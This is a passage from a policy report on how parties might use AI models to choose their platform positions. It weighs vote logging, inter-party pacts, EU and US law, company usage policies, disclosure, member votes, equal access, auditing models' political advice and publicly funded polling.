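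The party can use the log to measure whether it is delegating. The most revealing cases are those where the committee's first vote differed from the models' advice. Suppose this happens in 12 of 40 decisions. If the committee switches to the models' view in 11 of the 12, the models are close to deciding the platform. If it switches in only 4, they are probably just advising. The written reasons help show whether members switched because of new evidence or simply deferred to the models.

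The procedure is too slow and expensive for every line of a platform. A party could use it for the most important positions and for a random sample of minor ones, where people are most likely to defer to a model. The procedure also depends on people following it honestly. A committee member can consult a chatbot at home before the first vote, and a leader can present the committee with only the options a model recommended. Keeping a careful log of votes also won't give the committee real power if it has none, as some participants felt was the case at Labour's 2024 manifesto meeting.

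### Pacts between parties

A party that fears its rivals will use AI might be willing to hold back if they all agreed to. Parties have signed agreements on AI, but these cover the content voters see. Before the 2024 European Parliament election, alliances of European parties signed a code of conduct that included promises to label AI-generated content and not to mislead voters with it. France's National Rally published unlabelled AI images even though its European alliance had signed. Before Germany's 2025 election, most of the main parties made a fairness agreement that also covered AI content. The far-right AfD, which used AI-generated images heavily, was not part of it.

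In 2026, New Zealand's parties made separate voluntary statements rather than a pact, so each could change its own rules without breaking a promise to the others.

Journalists and rivals could catch violations of the European code because anyone can save a public advertising image and check whether it has a label. A pact against using AI for advice on positions would be much harder to enforce. A strategist can run a model on a laptop, and the resulting policy looks the same as one from a focus group. Parties could let an independent auditor inspect their logs after the election, but the auditor would not see conversations that staff had left out. Each party would have to trust its rivals not to cheat at the point in the campaign when cheating is most tempting.

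A pact about who makes decisions would be easier to check than a ban on AI advice. Parties could promise that an elected body will vote separately on each major position, after its members have recorded their own views. Dozens of people would take part, and some would probably complain if the leadership failed to hold a vote.

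## What the law covers and what regulators could add

Parties can't withdraw from a law as they can from a pact, but few existing laws govern how a party chooses its positions. Suppose a party leader privately asks an AI model whether to promise a rent freeze. The model recommends it, the leader agrees, and the promise goes into the platform without anyone else learning where it came from. In the European Union and the United States this appears to be legal, as long as the leader doesn't misuse voters' personal data or accept an illegal discount on the software. Germany requires a party congress to adopt the platform, but the leader doesn't have to tell the delegates who or what suggested each policy.

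### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management and human oversight. Point 8(b) of Annex III puts a system in this category if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how individuals vote. But it excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for campaign administration and logistics.

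A system sold as a way to find vote-winning policies seems to have the purpose that point 8(b) describes. The extra duties still do not apply to it, because voters see the party's promise of a rent freeze, not the model's recommendation. An ordinary chatbot may not have that purpose, since its maker did not build it to influence elections.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of how the rule would apply.

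| What a party uses AI for | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who sees a political advertisement | Yes |
| Persuading voters through a chatbot | Yes |
| Telling voters which party is closest to their views | Yes |
| Checking the tone of campaign texts that people wrote | Possibly, but it can be exempt |
| Drafting slogans for the party to review | No |
| Predicting which past donors will give again | No |
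| "Selecting topics to focus on" | No |

The last example matters most for platforms. It appears in the same sentence as scheduling rallies and assigning party members to them, so the Commission may have meant only the topics of rallies. On a broader reading, the draft treats choosing which issues to stress as logistics.

A European version of Team Mirai's public chatbot could therefore be high-risk if the party meant it to win support. But a leader who secretly took every position from a model would face no extra duties, whether they weighed its advice or accepted it automatically. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose determines its category, and human involvement can't change that purpose.

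The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, recommends in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) widening coverage to include systems that analyse voter data when their output feeds directly into activities aimed at voters. This would probably cover a product that picks an issue and then targets advertisements about it. It would be harder to apply to the rent freeze, where a person approves the policy and other people campaign on it. Guidelines only interpret the Act, so they can't remove an exclusion in its text. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, using powers the Act gives it, but only if the risk is serious enough to meet the Act's conditions.

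EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will therefore come too late for France's presidential election in spring 2027. Once the duties apply, parties will still be able to use high-risk systems that meet the requirements.

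### Political advertising and personal data

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) sets rules for political advertising. They took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*. Publishers must label political advertisements and identify their sponsors. Advertising is defined to include preparing a message for a party, so the regulation would cover a paid advertisement about the rent freeze. But a decision to support a freeze is not a message, and the regulation leaves the organisation of campaigns to other laws. A party that uses personal data to target online advertisements must disclose whether AI helped with the targeting, but not that AI chose the policy.

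The EU's strictest rules concern targeting. A party may use personal data to target online advertisements only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It may not profile them using sensitive data such as their political opinions. Much of what Obama's analysts did in 2012, such as combining a voter file with data from consumer companies, would probably be illegal for online advertising in the EU.

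These rules limit how a party delivers its message far more than how it decides what to stand for. They could shift some campaign spending from targeting to platform strategy, but probably not much, because detailed targeting adds little to a well-tested message.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts what a party can show a model. It treats political opinions as sensitive and bans the use of personal data that reveals them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception lets a party use data about its members and regular contacts for its own activities, with safeguards, but the party can't pass the data to outsiders without consent. A leader who pastes canvassers' notes with voters' names into a commercial chatbot could therefore break the law. The leader could ask about a rent freeze using national poll results, since percentages don't identify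 anybody. Synthetic voters built from census totals don't either, so data protection law does little to stop a party from using them.

### Parties' freedom in the United States

The U.S. Constitution protects parties from most laws about how they run themselves. The leading case is *Eu v. San Francisco County Democratic Central Committee* (1989), in which the Supreme Court struck down several California laws. One barred parties' governing bodies from endorsing candidates in primaries. Others prescribed who sat on parties' state committees, limited committee chairs to two years in office, and required chairs to alternate between the north and south of the state.

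The Court struck all of this down as a violation of the freedoms of speech and association. It held that a state may regulate a party's internal affairs only where necessary for orderly and fair elections. It rejected California's argument that the state had an interest in the democratic management of parties, because a state has no interest in protecting a party against itself.

A law forbidding a party leader to ask a model about rent freezes would almost certainly fail this test, and so would a law requiring party members to vote on the model's answer. The state would have to show that elections could not be fair without the law, and it is hard to see how it could do so when voters can still reject the policy. But the Court left room for rules that prevent fraud and corruption or protect members' civil rights. Rules against fraud and corruption could cover a secret payment from an AI company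 to a leader who adopts its model's advice.

The case also shows how regulating parties for their own good can harm them. In 1980 a Ku Klux Klan leader won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in the San Diego area. California's ban had prevented the party's official bodies from telling primary voters that they opposed him.

### When cheap AI is a campaign contribution

Federal law bans American companies from contributing to candidates, or to committees that give money to candidates. According to the Federal Election Commission's advisory opinion *AO 2022-23* (2022), a company makes an "in-kind" contribution if it provides a service for less than its "usual and normal charge", which is roughly the market price. If an AI company normally charges $500,000 for a strategy system and sells it to one campaign for $50,000, the other $450,000 is an illegal contribution.

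Companies can legally sell cheap services to campaigns if they offer other customers the same deal. *AO 2019-12* (Berg, 2019) describes how the FEC allowed Area 1 Security to sell campaigns protection against fraudulent emails for $1,337 a year, the price it charged organisations with fewer than 5,000 employees and limited funds. By the same reasoning, a leader can use the free public version of a chatbot without this counting as a contribution.

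The FEC (2018) also let Microsoft offer free extra account security specifically to campaigns and other election-related customers, because the offer was nonpartisan and had commercial motives. In *FEC Opens Door for Corporations to Give In-Kind Campaign Donations*, Campaign Legal Center warns that other companies could use this as a precedent and present political gifts as business decisions. An AI company could try the same argument for free strategy advice, but its case would be weaker than Microsoft's because the FEC also noted that better security would help keep foreigners out of American elections.

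These rules concern price and have no effect on the quality of the advice. A company could charge both parties the same and still supply a model that gives one of them worse recommendations.

Enforcement has also been weak. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported in October that the FEC had only two members, too few to enforce the law. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that senators were due to vote on 7 December on nominees who could restore its quorum. An AI company that gave a campaign an illegal discount during the midterms therefore ran little risk of a penalty before election day.

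### Germany's party congresses

Germany's constitution requires parties to organise themselves democratically, and its Political Parties Act gives the decision on party programmes to the party congress. Members or their delegates must meet at least every two years, and the rules on proposing motions must give minorities a fair chance to have their ideas discussed.

A congress could therefore reject the rent freeze. This power makes it harder for a single leader to delegate in secret. But delegates can only judge the policy itself. The law doesn't require the leadership to reveal that a model suggested the policy, nor does it require delegates to form a view before they hear the recommendation.

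The duty also seems to apply less strictly to election manifestos than to long-term programmes. Before the 2025 federal election, the executive boards of the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party adopted their joint manifesto without putting it to a congress. Even German law may therefore let a fairly small group decide the platform a party runs on.

### What AI companies allow

Companies' own rules are stricter than the law in some ways, though they differ and change often. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning. Anthropic dropped a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 but kept its bans on deceiving voters and on using its models to target them. A party leader's question about a rent freeze might break OpenAI's rule, depending on what counts as campaigning, but would probably be acceptable under Anthropic's.

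Both companies would struggle to tell that the question came from a party, because a student, a landlord or a journalist might ask the same thing. OpenAI cut off the two candidates who promised in 2024 to defer to chatbots, but those candidates had announced their plans publicly. If a party runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no company can see what the party asks.

### Requiring parties to disclose AI's role

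A law requiring parties to disclose how AI helped write their platforms would mainly reduce the electoral advantage of AI advice, because voters who dislike AI-chosen policies could vote against a party that used them. But disclosure could also help AI use spread faster, because if the winning party had to describe the AI it used, the losing parties would know which one to buy.

A party would have good reason to hide that a model chose one of its policies. Suppose admitting it would lose the party 0.2 points of vote share, and hiding it carries a one-in-ten chance of exposure. Disclosure would be the better choice only if exposure hurt the party more than losing 2 points. Inspectors could ask for records, but these could miss a strategist's use of a model on a personal phone. Parties could also disclose too much. If every platform carried the sentence "AI assisted in preparing this document",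 voters could not tell which parties had let a model choose their policies.

Regulators could more easily require parties to report what they pay for AI strategy services and to whom, because auditors can check invoices but not where an idea came from. American campaigns already report their payments to consultants, and Nyhan and Montgomery used those reports to trace strategies from one candidate to another. A reporting rule would miss cheap subscriptions, and it would also miss models that consultants use on a party's behalf unless the consultants had to report them too.

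Disclosure would reduce parties' privacy. People discuss bad ideas more freely if they don't expect them to become public, and opponents could use a detailed record of rejected policies against a party. A payment report reveals much less. An EU country would also have to word its law carefully, because the advertising regulation bars member states from adding their own transparency rules for political advertisements. A rule about how parties adopt platforms might be allowed, since the regulation doesn't cover the organisation of campaigns.

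### Requiring a members' vote

A compulsory vote would make AI advice harder to act on, though no less useful for winning elections. A leader who feared a rival's new model could no longer adopt an AI's latest recommendation overnight. A voting requirement is also easier to enforce than a disclosure requirement, because everyone can see whether a vote took place, and members who were shut out have a reason to complain to a court.

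Parties can satisfy such a law without giving members much power. The leadership can put the whole platform to a single yes-or-no vote a week before the launch, when rejecting it would wreck the campaign. It can also keep the membership small. Geert Wilders set up the Dutch Party for Freedom with himself as its only individual member, so a members' vote there would be a formality. A useful law would need to let members propose amendments and vote separately on major positions, as many German party congresses do.

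The main drawback of requiring member votes is that it would limit freedom of association, since some people may want to join a party in which the leader decides. After the *Eu* ruling, American states could probably only encourage votes, for example by offering public money to parties that hold them, and even that might face a legal challenge. There is also a democratic drawback, because members are not typical voters, and a law that slowed down AI advice would also slow a party's response to a real change in what the public wants.

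### Equal terms for all parties

Governments could require AI companies that sell to one party to offer every party the same models, prices and conditions. This would reduce the fear that a rival has something nobody else can buy. It would also limit a company's ability to help the party whose AI policy it prefers.

American contribution law already does part of this for prices. The EU's advertising regulation has a narrower version that stops advertising firms from refusing customers solely because of where in the EU they live or are based. Neither law requires a company to serve a party whose politics it dislikes.

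A regulator could compare contracts and price lists and ask for the settings each customer received, but it would have more trouble with informal help. A company's best engineers might spend their weekends advising a campaign they support, and American law generally lets people volunteer. Companies could also design a product that only one party wants, or stop selling to parties altogether. Refusing to sell to any party would be equal treatment in a sense, but it would favour parties with the staff to run their own models.

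An equal-access rule would take away AI companies' freedom to choose their customers. A company might have to help a party that wants to abolish elections, and its employees could reasonably object. The rule would make competition fairer, but the pressure to delegate would stay about as strong. Parties' use of AI would not fall and might rise, because every party would have access to the same tool and one less reason not to use it. If they all then followed the same model, they would share its mistakes.

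### Auditing models' political advice

An independent auditor could test whether a model gives parties accurate and even-handed advice. The simplest measure is the accuracy of its forecasts. The auditor would ask the model how many people would support each of 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing proposals, then poll the public on all 200. If the model overestimates support for one side's proposals more than for the other's, its advice is biased.

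Such an audit could find only a large tilt. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, an auditor with 100 proposals on each side would have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of about 3 points. Detecting a tilt of 1 point would take about 1,000 proposals on each side, far more than anyone is likely to poll.

Publishing audit results would make parties less likely to copy whatever system a winner used, because they could look at a system's record instead of its vendor's story about one famous upset. But a good result would also advertise the model, and more parties might stop questioning its advice. Auditors should therefore include how the model compares with ordinary pollsters and with guessing that every proposal has average support.

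Regulators could make audits a condition of selling political advice and test the version customers get. A company might tune its model to do well on the test, so the auditor would need new proposals for each audit. Parties could avoid audited products by training a free model themselves, as El and Zou did. They would lose the assurance of an audit, but some would accept that in return for secrecy.

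The greatest danger of audits is that a government could use them to control what models say about politics. Officials who decide what counts as neutral advice could label unwelcome forecasts as biased. This would be harder if audits compared forecasts with polls instead of judging whether advice is "fair", because anyone can check the numbers. It would also be safer if the auditor could publish scores but not ban models.

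### Paying for open polling

A government could fund large, regular surveys on policy and publish the questions, methods and anonymous answers. Parties fear a rival's model partly because they think it gives the rival information about voters that they lack. If everyone had more survey data from real people, a secret model would add less. Small parties would gain most, since they can't afford much polling of their own.

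Publishing government-funded opinion surveys would require almost no enforcement against parties, because it wouldn't forbid them anything. They could still commission private polls and use models to analyse them. The government would only have to publish every survey on time, including those that embarrassed ministers. A fixed publication date and an independent board would help, especially if opposition parties could choose some of the questions. Whoever chooses the questions has some power over which issues get attention, and this is the main way the surveys would limit political freedom. Taxpayers would also be funding something that politicians use to win votes.

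Open polling could have two unwelcome effects. Models draw on polls, so better public data would also improve their forecasts, though rival parties would all have access to the same data. Open polling could also make parties chase votes more, because it would reduce uncertainty, which according to Lindvall and his co-authors encourages leaders to follow their convictions. A leader who could see that 58% of voters supported a rent freeze might adopt it as automatically as one who got the recommendation from a model. But party members, journalists and opponents could read the same survey and ask the leader about the answers of people who would lose out.
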